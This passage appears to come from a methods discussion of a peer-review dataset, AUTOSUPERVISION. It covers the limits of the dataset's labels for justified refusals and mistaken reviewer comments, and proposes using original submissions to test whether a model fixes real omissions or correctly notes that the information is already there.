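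The labels in *AUTOSUPERVISION* don't identify justified refusals. If an author explains why a request makes no sense and the reviewer accepts this, the concern is probably labeled as resolved with no visible change to the paper. The same labels could apply if the reviewer gave up. Authors may also make a change they consider pointless to get published, which would count as a success.

Without the earlier versions, it is harder to find comments that were wrong from the start. Suppose a reviewer complains that a trial summary omits who stopped the trial, and the final version names the monitoring board. The reviewer may have overlooked this detail in the first version, or the author may have added it later, in which case the complaint was correct. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* acknowledges that checking criticisms against the final paper can make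 too many of them look mistaken. With the original submissions, researchers could separate the correct comments from the mistaken ones and give a model both kinds. They could then count how often it fixes real omissions and how often it correctly replies that the information is already there.
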